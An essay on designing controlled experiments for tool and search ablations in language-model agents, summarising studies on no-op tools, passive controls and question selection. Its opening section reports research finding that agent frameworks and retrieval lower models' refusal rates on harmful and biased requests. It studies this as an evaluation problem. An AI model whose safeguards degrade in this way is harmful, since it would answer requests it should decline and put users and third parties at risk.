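A larger difference can come from comparing a bare model with a finished agent. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, by Cheng Yu and colleagues, measured how often models refuse biased or harmful requests. The bare models answered through an API with no retrieval. The agents ran on two ready-made harnesses, Agno and AutoGen, and searched either Wikipedia or the web. One of the tests used questions about stereotypes, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. The refusal rates on it were:

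| Model | Bare model | Wikipedia (Agno) | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 79% | 58% | 79% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 80% | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| Gemma3-4B | 96% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 84% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 84% | 79% | 70% |

Every agent refused less often than its bare model, as on the other three tests, so the drop is well established. (It is less clear whether the drop is harmful on this test, because some of the questions have factual answers that an agent could look up.) But each agent gained both a search tool and a framework with its own instructions and loop, so the comparison cannot separate how much each contributed to the drop.

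The choice of framework can matter a lot. Qwen's refusal rate fell by 32 points in Agno but by only 11 in AutoGen, although both web agents used the same search engine, DuckDuckGo. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Qwen is an extreme case, though. For LLaMA, the two frameworks were within a point of each other.

Instructions alone can also change refusal rates by this much. When Yu and colleagues added instructions to consider ethical and safety concerns, Gemma's refusal rate in AutoGen rose from 46% to 82%, while the search tool stayed the same. They argue that safety instructions help only partly, since most agents still refused less often than the bare models. The increase is also evidence that a framework's prompt could have caused much of the original drop.

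To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied the retrieval in Wikipedia agents built on LLaMA. The simplest agent made one query and read one document. A second searched in four rounds and retrieved ten documents each time. A third had the same limits as the second but better queries, which raised the share of relevant documents among its top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. Reading a single document lowered refusals noticeably, and reading more lowered them only slightly further. More accurate retrieval did not restore refusals, although the third agent often did slightly better on safety than the second.

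Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text changes the model's behavior, regardless of the text's quantity or quality. But all three agents were also given agent instructions and run in an agent loop. If the instructions or loop caused the drop, varying the retrieval would have produced much the same pattern.

The paper blames the agent's instructions for the drop in refusals, but suggests that retrieved text may also contribute by leading the model to summarize information rather than judge whether a request is safe. The instructions could lower refusals even if the agent retrieved nothing.

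The missing control is the same framework with search disabled. If Qwen, running in Agno without search, refused 70% of the stereotype questions, the framework would account for 20 points of the 32-point drop and search for the other 12. If it refused about 90%, search would account for nearly all of the drop, and if it refused about 58%, for almost none. Ideally, the control would be run both with and without the retrieval instructions, because they could also contribute to the drop.

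Other results in the paper support a broader effect but don't fill this gap. LLaMA's refusal rate on harmful web tasks fell from 82% to 36% with a third framework, DSPy. Refusals also fell for Gemma models at every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters. An Agno agent with search alone refused 76% of the stereotype questions, while one that also had tools such as a calculator and Python refused 66%. This comparison is the closest to an ablation because the framework stays the same, but it adds several tools at once.

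The same caution applies to the paper's reported gain in accuracy. LLaMA's answers to questions based on Wikipedia rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale when it ran as a Wikipedia agent. Retrieval probably explains most of that gain, but the agent loop also gives the model more steps, which could have contributed.

### Audit the requests

The surest way to find accidental differences is to save what the harness actually sends in each condition and compare it line by line. In this invented example, lines marked with a minus sign appear only with search off, and lines marked with a plus sign only with search on:

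```
  "model": "example-model-2026-09-01",
- "max_tokens": 4096,
+ "max_tokens": 1024,
- "system": "Reply with one option number.",
+ "system": "You are a careful researcher. Reply with one option number.",
+ "tools": [{"type": "web_search"}]
```

Only the last line should be there. The search-on model also has a quarter of the output allowance and an instruction to be careful, which could push its score in opposite directions. The audit goes as follows:

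1. Save complete requests and responses at the point where the harness sends and receives them. Prompt templates are not enough, since GPT-5 mini's system prompt existed in the code and never reached the model.
2. Choose a question and compare its requests from the two conditions with a file-comparison program, ignoring timestamps and request numbers.
3. Give a reason for every line that differs. If the line doesn't follow from the tool or from the chosen prompt policy, fix it.
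4. Count the requests for each question. Extra calls are normal when the agent searches, but an extra call that only reformats the answer should occur in both conditions or neither.
5. Compare both requests with the written plan for the experiment. A fault that affects both conditions equally, like GPT-5 mini's missing prompt, will not show up when they are compared only with each other.
6. Compare the input-token counts that the provider reports for the first request in each condition. The saved requests do not contain text that the provider adds, but the token counts include it.
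7. Test the search indicator on a few questions that clearly need a search and a few that clearly don't, and read the raw responses. An indicator that gives the same value for all of them is probably broken.
8. Repeat the comparison for every model, and for at least one question that needed a retry.

Most of this can be done before the main run, in an hour or two with a handful of questions. Doing it afterwards is harder and sometimes impossible. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found their faulty prompts by reading the code, but they had not stored the raw responses, so they could not check any of their five search indicators against what the models had done.

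## Add control conditions between no tool and a working tool

Comparing an agent with and without a tool measures only the net effect, which can hide large effects that cancel out. If the retrieved text raises the score by 20 points, while the tool definition and the extra step of writing queries lower it by 20, the net effect is zero, the same as for a tool that does nothing.

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng et al., 2026) tested five models as web-browsing agents, with and without ready-made functions that replace long series of clicks. On one benchmark, the same set of functions lowered GPT-5's success rate by 2.0 points and raised GPT-5-nano's by 4.2. GPT-5 may have done worse because some functions failed or because the list of functions distracted it, but comparing its scores with and without the functions can't show which.

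Medical trials have a similar problem, since patients may improve just because someone is treating them. A trial with three groups (no treatment, placebo and drug) can separate this effect from the effect of the drug's ingredients. The first is the placebo group's result minus the untreated group's, and the second is the drug group's result minus the placebo group's. In a tool ablation, the placebo is the no-op tool, which the model can call but which returns nothing useful.

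### Seven conditions instead of two

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a series of such controls in *Are Tools All We Need?*. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on 500 school-level word problems from GSM8K, with a calculator as the only tool, and on 357 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They also made four more versions of each question by adding on-topic but unnecessary sentences. In a problem about how many clips Natalia sold, an added sentence might mention that Ethan sold clips to other people. The scores below are averages across all five versions.

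| Condition | What the model gets | Qwen3-4B on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reasoning | Instructions to reason step by step, no tools | 85.44% |
| Format only | The prompt format used for tool calls, but no tool | 84.84% |
| No-op tool | A calculator it can call, with a stub in place of the result | 30.64% |
| Working tool | A real calculator | 52.08% |
| Correct answer from the tool | A calculator that always returns the right final answer | 89.20% |
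| Clean evidence | A real calculator, and a problem without the added sentences | 52.48% |
| One round | A real calculator, with all calls in a single turn | 47.72% |

The first four conditions form a chain in which each step adds one thing. Zhang and colleagues define three differences along it:

- Formatting cost = format only − plain reasoning
- Protocol cost = no-op tool − format only
- Execution gain = working tool − no-op tool

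When these are added, the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves the net effect:

Working tool − plain reasoning = formatting cost + protocol cost + execution gain

For Qwen3-4B on the word problems, this gives:

(84.84 − 85.44) + (30.64 − 84.84) + (52.08 − 30.64) = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36

An ordinary comparison would show only that the model did 33 points worse with a calculator. The split suggests that the calculator's results help, and that the damage comes from having to work through tool calls. The other models show the same pattern on GSM8K:

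| Task | Model | Formatting cost | Protocol cost | Execution gain | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
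| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

The added sentences don't explain the loss, although Zhang and colleagues present their result as a finding about distracting text. On the original word problems, which lacked those sentences, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with plain reasoning and 51.2% with the calculator, a wider gap than the average. The other two models also had wider gaps on the original problems.

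The remaining conditions help locate the problem. Removing the added sentences raised Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.40 points, while a calculator that returned the right final answer raised it by 37. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.24% with that calculator, compared with 90.72% with plain reasoning. The control itself may be partly responsible, because the calculator returns the final answer even when the model enters an intermediate step. For example, one problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A model that enters 48 ÷ 2 to find May's sales gets 72 back, and might then add 48 to it.

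### Why HotpotQA looks different

On HotpotQA, the tools search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. Qwen3-4B loses about as much from the protocol as it gains from executing the tools, and its net loss is 2.47 points. For the larger models, every component is below 2 points. Their net losses are about 20 and 11 answers out of 1,785, which could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad step ruins an arithmetic answer, whereas a model can often recover a fact from partial evidence or from memory. A simpler reason is that all the conditions share the same context. The search tool looks through sentences the model can already read, so the model loses little information when a no-op replaces the tool. HotpotQA in this form is therefore a poor guide to web search, which mainly supplies text the model doesn't have.

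The scoring also differs. Qwen3-4B's answers had to match the reference exactly, while the larger models' answers only had to contain it. Wordier answers could therefore explain some of the small model's larger drops in score on HotpotQA.

### What the 54 points contain

Unlike a patient given a placebo, a model can see that its tool returned nothing, so the "protocol cost" includes any confusion the stub causes. Some confusion is likely on GSM8K, because the calculator agent's prompt includes the instruction "do NOT compute in your head". If the no-op condition uses the same prompt, as the design implies, a model that obeys has no way to reach the answer, and the condition's score of 30.64% partly measures how often the model disobeyed.

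Suppose the no-op stub confuses the model and lowers its score by *c* points. The true effect of the protocol is then −54.20 + *c*, and the true execution gain is 21.44 − *c*. If *c* = 20, these become −34.20 and +1.44, so the calculator's results add almost nothing. The net effect is −33.36 whatever the value of *c*. The same error would inflate the measured effect of retrieved content in a search ablation, because that effect is also measured against a no-op tool.

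Comparing the working calculator directly with the format alone, without the no-op condition, gives a firmer figure. Qwen3-4B scored 32.76 points lower with the working calculator. Unless the calculator's results do harm, the protocol must lower this model's score by at least that much, which is a large drop. The same comparison shows a drop of only 2.80 points for Qwen3-32B and 10.16 for GPT-4.1-mini. The protocol could therefore lower Qwen3-32B's score by anywhere from 2.80 to 27.64 points.

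Even the well-supported part of the accuracy loss may come more from this harness than from tool calling in general. The plain-reasoning prompt asks for the working first and the answer last. The calculator prompt asks for the final answer before a brief explanation, which leaves less room to reason. Qwen3-4B averaged only 1.41 calls per problem, and Zhang and colleagues classify 58% of its wrong answers as having too few successful calculations.

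They also trained a small classifier to detect when the model was about to stop too early and make it call the tool again. On held-out problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%, and to 74.88% when the added prompt also told the model to reason in words first. Much of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from answering too early, which better instructions could prevent. The agent runs used for this classifier had to begin with a tool call. If the main runs did too, the net losses come from forced tool use, and an agent free to skip the calculator might lose less accuracy.

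Empty results did much less harm to DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two image-reading agents that write code to crop images or calculate. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept each tool call in the transcript but replaced its result with an empty placeholder. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, DeepEyesV2's score fell only from 72.5 to 71.2, and Thyme's from 71.9 to 71.3. Both agents could still reach an answer by looking at the image and reasoning about it.

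With a no-op search tool, the prompt should also allow the model to answer from memory. The tool can return the empty list that a real search returns when nothing matches. Testing two wordings of the tool's response on a small sample first can show whether the tool itself is affecting the answers. It is if the score differs by several points between them.

These losses also vary greatly between models. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, an unnecessary tool cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 99.4% to 23.4%, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%. Three models and two tasks are too few to establish a typical loss from the tool protocol, so experimenters need to measure it for their own agent.

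### Capability overlap

Zhang and colleagues use a measure they call capability overlap to explain why the agent doesn't beat plain reasoning even if the calculator's results help. They take the questions that a model got right with the working tool but wrong with the no-op tool, and calculate the share that it also got right by plain reasoning.

| Task | Model | Questions the tool helped | Capability overlap | Plain-reasoning accuracy, all questions |
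| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 673 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 669 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 332 | 88.0% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 58 | 67.2% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 56.1% | 87.1% |

On GSM8K, the calculator mostly restored answers that the model could already produce without it. Of the 673 questions where the calculator helped Qwen3-4B, there were only 70 that the model could not answer without it (counting each version of a question separately). This suggests that a calculator adds little to these models on easy arithmetic.

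The high percentages are less striking when compared with the last column, though. Plain reasoning solved 85–91% of all GSM8K questions, so a random selection of questions would have shown about the same overlap. The larger models' results on HotpotQA are more informative because their overlap is well below their overall accuracy. There, the tools helped mainly with questions the models found hard, although this conclusion rests on only 19 and 25 questions that plain reasoning got wrong.

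Guo and colleagues used a related measure, the share of problems solved with tools that were also solved by the same agent without tools or by a separately trained text-only model. It was 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. Counting a problem if either one solved it raises these figures somewhat. In 9.3% of the cases where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it correctly answered a problem that it got wrong without tools, and in 9.4% it did the reverse. Some changes in each direction are probably due to chance, but answers clearly changed even though the net effect was near zero.

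### The order of the steps changes the split

Zhang and colleagues add the protocol first and the results second. Adding them in the other order can give different values, because a result may be worth more or less depending on whether the call is there too. Guo and colleagues tested both, since they also ran a condition that kept the tool's result and deleted the call. These are DeepEyesV2's scores on MathVerse, another set of visual math problems:

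| | No result | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool call | 48.6 | 40.2 |
| Tool call | 48.0 | 52.2 |

Adding the call first lowers the score by 0.6 points, and adding the result then raises it by 4.2. In the reverse order, the result lowers it by 8.4 and the call raises it by 12.0. The net gain is 3.6 points either way, but the effect of the result changes sign, probably because a result makes little sense without the code that produced it. A report that splits a net effect into steps should therefore give their order. The four conditions here differ in more than the call and the result, because the one with neither also used a prompt that forbade code.

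### Replace the tool with the information it shows

Some tools also reveal information while doing their job. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by querying databases. One of its tools translates a structured request into SQL. The agent sees the real names of the tables and columns only in the translated query, so removing the tool also removes the agent's access to those names.

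As a control, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the translator with a read-only lookup, which returns the names the agent asks about but writes no SQL. The translator's own contribution is the score with the translator minus the score with the lookup. The value of seeing the names is the score with the lookup minus the score with neither. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Databases | Translator | Lookup | Neither | Net effect of translator | Translator's own contribution | Value of seeing names |
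| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| SQLite, names replaced by codes | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |

On BigQuery, the net effect isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it combines two large, significant effects in opposite directions. When meaningless codes replace the names, the agent can no longer guess them. The lookup still does better than the translator, even though the translator looks indispensable in this condition.

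This control works only if both tools show the agent the same information, so Khoeurn and colleagues checked whether they did. On SQLite, the agent saw an average of 19.7 column names in each condition before its final query, including 90% of the needed columns with the translator and 92% with the lookup. The prompts still differed, so the researchers removed the detailed instructions and worked examples from both. The translator's own contribution then fell from −8.4 to −12.3, so the extra instructions and examples had not caused the loss.

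Another kind of placebo returns ordinary-looking content unrelated to the task. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) examines a memory system that suggests tools for an agent to try. Three models scored 0.603, 0.620 and 0.554 with its real suggestions, and 0.571, 0.663 and 0.553 with random ones. Telling the agent to try the available tools before giving up produced a comparable gain, so the benefit seems to come from trying more tools. For web search, the equivalent control returns pages retrieved for a different question. This avoids an odd-looking empty result, but irrelevant pages can also mislead a model.

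### The passive control

A passive control gives the model documents directly in the prompt and no search tool. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used one to study whether the first search result sways an agent. They wrote questions about fictional people and events, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. On the first results page, they swapped the order of a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, then measured how much more often the agent gave the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first.

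In the passive control, the model received all five relevant documents in full, and the first one again supported either the right or the wrong answer. The table shows the increase in wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the ten models.

| Model | Searching | Passive control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 |
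| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 |

The passive control isolates how a model weighs evidence that it doesn't have to find. Only one of the ten models, Qwen3-Next, showed a detectable order effect in this control, so the order effect during search seems to arise while the agent is gathering evidence. Opus 5's results fit this explanation well. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened a document supporting the right answer, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142 trials. MiniMax's results fit less well, since it gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening a document supporting the right answer.

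The two set-ups differ in more than who finds the documents:

- The search prompt describes "a document search system" and tells the model to use its tools. The passive prompt tells it to use "the reference material provided". The instructions about reasoning and answer format are the same.
- A searching agent sees nine-word snippets and has three tool calls to spend on searching and opening documents. The passive model gets every relevant document in full.
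- The passive runs shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order, so more than the first position changed.
- The passive runs came from an earlier round of experiments.

Xiao and Yu treat the comparison as one between whole settings. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't mean high accuracy, because a model can also decline to choose, as GLM-5 did in well over half the trials in the passive control.

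An experimenter testing web search can match the search-on condition more closely by saving the text the search tool returned for each question and giving it to the same model without the tool. The score in this passive condition minus the closed-book score measures what the text adds, and the search-on score minus the passive score measures how much the process of searching helps or hurts. The passive prompt still lacks the tool definition and search instructions, and the model receives the text in one block instead of between its own queries. The passive model also benefits from queries it didn't have to write.

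Retrieved text makes the context longer, which could affect answers regardless of the text's content. Xiao and Yu controlled for length in another experiment, where they gave agents a record of ten earlier, unproductive searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 100% of trials with no record, 87% with a neutral record of similar length, and 23.5% with the record of unproductive searches. Length therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop, and the record's content for the other 63.5.

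### Which control to use

Each control requires another full set of runs, so few experiments can include them all. A no-op tool is the best single addition for finding out whether retrieved text causes the gain. The passive control is more useful for deciding whether a simpler system, which fetches documents once and has no agent loop, would do as well.

| Control | Question it answers | Main weakness |
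| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-call format without a tool | Does the prompt format alone change the answers? | Other wording may change along with the format |
| Visible but disabled tool | Does the tool's definition alone change the answers? | Users without the tool never see such a prompt |
| No-op tool | What do tool calls do when they return nothing? | The empty result may confuse the model |
| Results from another question | Does it matter what the results say? | Irrelevant text may mislead the model |
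| Evidence-blocked search, in which no document supports the right answer | Does the gain depend on finding supporting evidence? | The remaining documents may still contain clues |
| Neutral text of the same length | Does a longer context alone change the answers? | No text is perfectly neutral |
| Read-only substitute | Does the agent need what the tool does, or only what it shows? | The two tools may show different information |
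| Passive control | How well does the model use documents it didn't have to find? | The prompt and the timing of the text differ |
| Tool that returns the right answer | Can the agent make use of a perfect result? | The answer may not fit the model's request |
| One round of calls | Do repeated calls help? | The model may pack several calls into one round |

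## Choose questions with the model's own knowledge in mind

Even when two conditions differ only in the tool, the measured effect depends on the questions the experimenter chose, because it is an average over them. Search adds little to an answer the model already remembers, but it can add a great deal to an answer about last week's news.

Suppose that search moves a model's accuracy from 98% to 97% on questions it remembers, and from 20% to 80% on questions about recent events. These figures are invented. The effect over the whole test is:

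Effect = (share remembered × effect on remembered) + (share recent × effect on recent)

| Remembered | Recent | Search off | Search on | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 59.0% | 88.5% | +29.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.2% | 95.3% | +5.1 |
| 99% | 1% | 97.2% | 96.8% | −0.4 |

Every row uses the same model, prompts and search engine, but someone who read only the last column might conclude that search is very useful, slightly useful or harmful, depending on the row.

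Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results for GPT-5 mini are close to this example. With search, the model gained 46 points on the 200 news questions. It searched on only 2 of the 200 general-knowledge questions, so search can hardly have changed its score there. Its gain over all 400 questions was therefore about 23 points, and a test with one news question in ten would have shown a gain of less than 5.

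### One model, three sets of questions

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without search on questions whose answers change over time, taken from three existing benchmarks. FreshQA has fairly general questions, InfoDeepSeek has questions that need several searches, and SealQA has questions that were each revised until leading models consistently failed them. The table shows accuracy without and with search for four of the models.

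| Model | FreshQA | InfoDeepSeek | SealQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 → 75.5 (+18.4) | 35.5 → 64.5 (+29.0) | 15.6 → 56.2 (+40.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 → 85.7 (+16.3) | 54.8 → 77.4 (+22.6) | 29.7 → 54.7 (+25.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9 → 79.6 (+36.7) | 22.6 → 35.5 (+12.9) | 15.6 → 32.8 (+17.2) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.7 → 69.4 (+36.7) | 3.2 → 16.1 (+12.9) | 4.7 → 17.2 (+12.5) |

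Gemini's gain more than doubles from the first set to the last. Its closed-book score is lower on SealQA, so search has more room to improve it. But a low closed-book score doesn't guarantee a large gain, because questions the model can't answer alone may also be too hard for it with search. GPT-OSS-120B answered almost none of the SealQA questions correctly without search, yet gained only 12.5 points with it.

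The comparison between models also depends on the question set. Claude Opus gained twice as much as Gemini on FreshQA but less than half as much on SealQA. The percentages imply that the three sets contained only 49, 31 and 64 questions, so one question in the smallest set, InfoDeepSeek, is worth 3.2 points. The reversal between Opus and Gemini is probably too large to be due to chance results on a few questions, but the smaller differences in the table could be.

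### Old facts and remembered facts

A model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends, is not enough to decide what it knows, because the model can lack facts that were public before then. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about facts from before and after their cut-offs. The 783 older questions came from an existing dataset. Without search, both models missed about half of these. Search raised GPT-5 mini's score from 52.3% to 84.6% and Claude Haiku's from 41.4% to 74.7%.

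Kale also counted how individual answers changed on the older questions where the models searched:

| Model | Wrong, then right with search | Right, then wrong with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 295 of 438 (67%) | 33 of 243 (14%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 246 of 363 (68%) | 26 of 244 (11%) |

These rates give another way to write the effect of a tool:

Effect = (share wrong without it × share of those it corrects) − (share right without it × share of those it spoils)

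At GPT-5 mini's rates, the gain would disappear on a set of questions where the model already knew 83% of the answers. These rates are rough. GPT-5 mini's counts don't fit its headline accuracy, because the model would have reached only 77.5% even if it had correctly answered every question it didn't search on. Some of the answers that search seemed to spoil would probably also have changed in a second run without search.

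How often search makes an answer worse can depend on the topic. In the small test reported in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, search made numerical estimates worse overall. The estimate with search was better than the one without it in 47% of cases for one set of health statistics, 25% for another, and 38% for personality data.

To test knowledge from after the cut-off, Kale rewrote 288 questions to ask about the present, such as who now runs a company that has changed its chief executive. With search available, GPT-5 mini got 68.4% right and Claude Haiku 60.8%. Kale didn't test the models with search turned off, assuming that a model can't know a fact that changed after its training. If that is true, search added 68.4 and 60.8 points, about twice the gains on the older questions. The results partly support the assumption, because neither model got any of these questions right when it didn't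 search.

Models can sometimes answer questions about recent events without search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' cut-offs, and excluded changes announced more than about two weeks before the latest cut-off. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search. A model may be able to infer a new value from older information. Multiple-choice questions make this easier. Without search, the five models Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested got 69–79% right on the news questions they chose to answer, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four real options. Running the questions with search off costs little and measures how many the model can answer on its own, so evaluators don't have to assume the score is zero.

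Models also differ in what they remember. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) gave small and mid-sized models questions with no search tool. The models answered many HotpotQA questions, but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Larger models know far more of the BrowseComp answers, so an experimenter should sort the questions separately for each model.

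### How much of BrowseComp needs search

BrowseComp's questions describe something obscure through a series of clues, and its designers meant them to require persistent browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* found that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of them without any tools.

That score is a pass@4, which means the model makes four attempts at each question and the question counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. It is therefore higher than the accuracy a user would get from one answer. MiniMax's average accuracy could be anywhere from 11%, if it got each solved question right only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time. With tools, MiniMax scored 73.0% on pass@4 but averaged 60.4% across its four attempts.

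The closed-book instructions probably raised the score further, since they told the models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, and four different guesses give a model four chances to be right. A high pass@4 is still good evidence that the model can produce the answer without a web page, which is what matters when sorting questions.

A model that starts with a high score also has less to gain. On BrowseComp, tools raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4. These gains equal 51% of the share of questions MiniMax missed without tools and 62% of the share DeepSeek missed. DeepSeek still benefits more by this measure, but the gap is much smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, MiniMax gained only 5.8 points, probably because web pages rarely supply the reasoning such questions need.

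In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report their search agent's scores with and without tools. The agent had the lowest tool-free score of the systems compared and improved substantially with tools. The researchers argue that this gain is a better sign of search ability than the final score, because the final score also rewards recalling answers from the model's own knowledge.

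More developers should publish both scores. The gain alone can mislead, because a model that knows less can show a larger gain. REDSearcher's tools also include a Python interpreter, Google Scholar and Google Maps, so its gain isn't due to web search alone. Chu and colleagues also used closed-book answering to build their training questions, discarding any that a model answered correctly without tools. An experimenter who filters a test this way will overestimate how much search helps users, because users also ask about things the model knows.

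### Search with the evidence removed

The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers also tested what happens when search works but can't find the answer. They used the document collection from BrowseComp-Plus, in which annotators have marked the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and left two kinds: irrelevant ones, and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The models could search as usual. These are the pass@4 scores in *LiveBrowseComp*:

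| Model | Closed-book | Evidence-blocked search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. An agent that ignored useless results and answered from memory would have scored about the same either way, so something in the search condition made these models miss questions they could otherwise answer.

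The researchers' explanation is that agents use search mainly to confirm answers they have already guessed from memory, and struggle when they find no support. To test this, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning rather than from search results, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

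This is evidence that the models' own ideas drive much of the searching, but it's weaker evidence of a fault. Someone solving a riddle about an obscure film would also think of candidates and look them up, so most of their queries would count as coming from their own reasoning. A good searcher differs from a poor one by dropping a candidate when the evidence is against it, and we can't tell from a query's origin whether the model does this.

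Alternatively, the remaining documents may have misled the models. The hard negatives are pages that resemble the correct ones, and they probably rise to the top of the results when the correct pages are removed. The blocked condition would then measure how susceptible a model is to misleading documents, whether or not it began with a belief to confirm.

Hu and colleagues found this vulnerability in other models. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro got a question wrong with search, the researchers reran the model with only the documents that supported the answer. If it then answered correctly, they added the other retrieved documents back. The most common kind of failure was a wrong answer at this last step, so in these cases the extra documents kept the models from giving answers they could otherwise reach.

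Rousseau and colleagues tested how different kinds of bad documents affect an agent's answers. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document per query, and controlled whether the document was relevant and whether it was true. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 34% of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59% when every document was relevant but false. SpiqaDR, a small agent trained on scientific literature, declined to answer 38% of the time with irrelevant documents but only 15% with false ones. Agents seem to find plausible documents harder to dismiss. The hard negatives in the blocked collection are less extreme than these false documents, because they are mostly real pages about something similar.

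The prompts may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best answer, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources, avoid "unsupported speculation" and answer once they had enough information. A model following the search prompt may therefore decline to guess when it finds no support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran with its thinking switched off in the closed-book condition, which could have affected its score there.

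All three explanations could be partly right, and the published scores can't separate them. Three further tests could:

- Use the same instructions about guessing in both conditions. If the gap shrinks, the prompts caused part of it.
- Run blocked search once with only the irrelevant documents and once with only the hard negatives. A much lower score with the hard negatives would support the second explanation.
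- Count refusals and wrong answers separately, and check whether the wrong answers appear in the retrieved documents. An agent that repeats a wrong answer from a document has been misled, while one that reports finding nothing may just be following its prompt.

The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% is large enough that I expect some of it to remain after the first test. Until someone runs these tests, the safest conclusion is that a search tool can keep a model from giving answers it knows when the supporting documents are missing.

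### Questions about the past 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, to keep models from answering from memory. The researchers started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They dropped events whose answers might soon change. They also dropped widely covered events, because developers may update models with famous news within days. Annotators then wrote questions with at least one recent clue each. Reviewers removed any question that people could answer from older pages, or that any of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

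A question can depend on recent information even if its answer is older. One question describes a vulnerability disclosed in 2026, uses its severity score to identify an older vulnerability in an email marketing tool, and asks when the older one occurred. The answer is 2020, but following the clues to it requires finding the 2026 disclosure.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp, and each model scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of annotators, who had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

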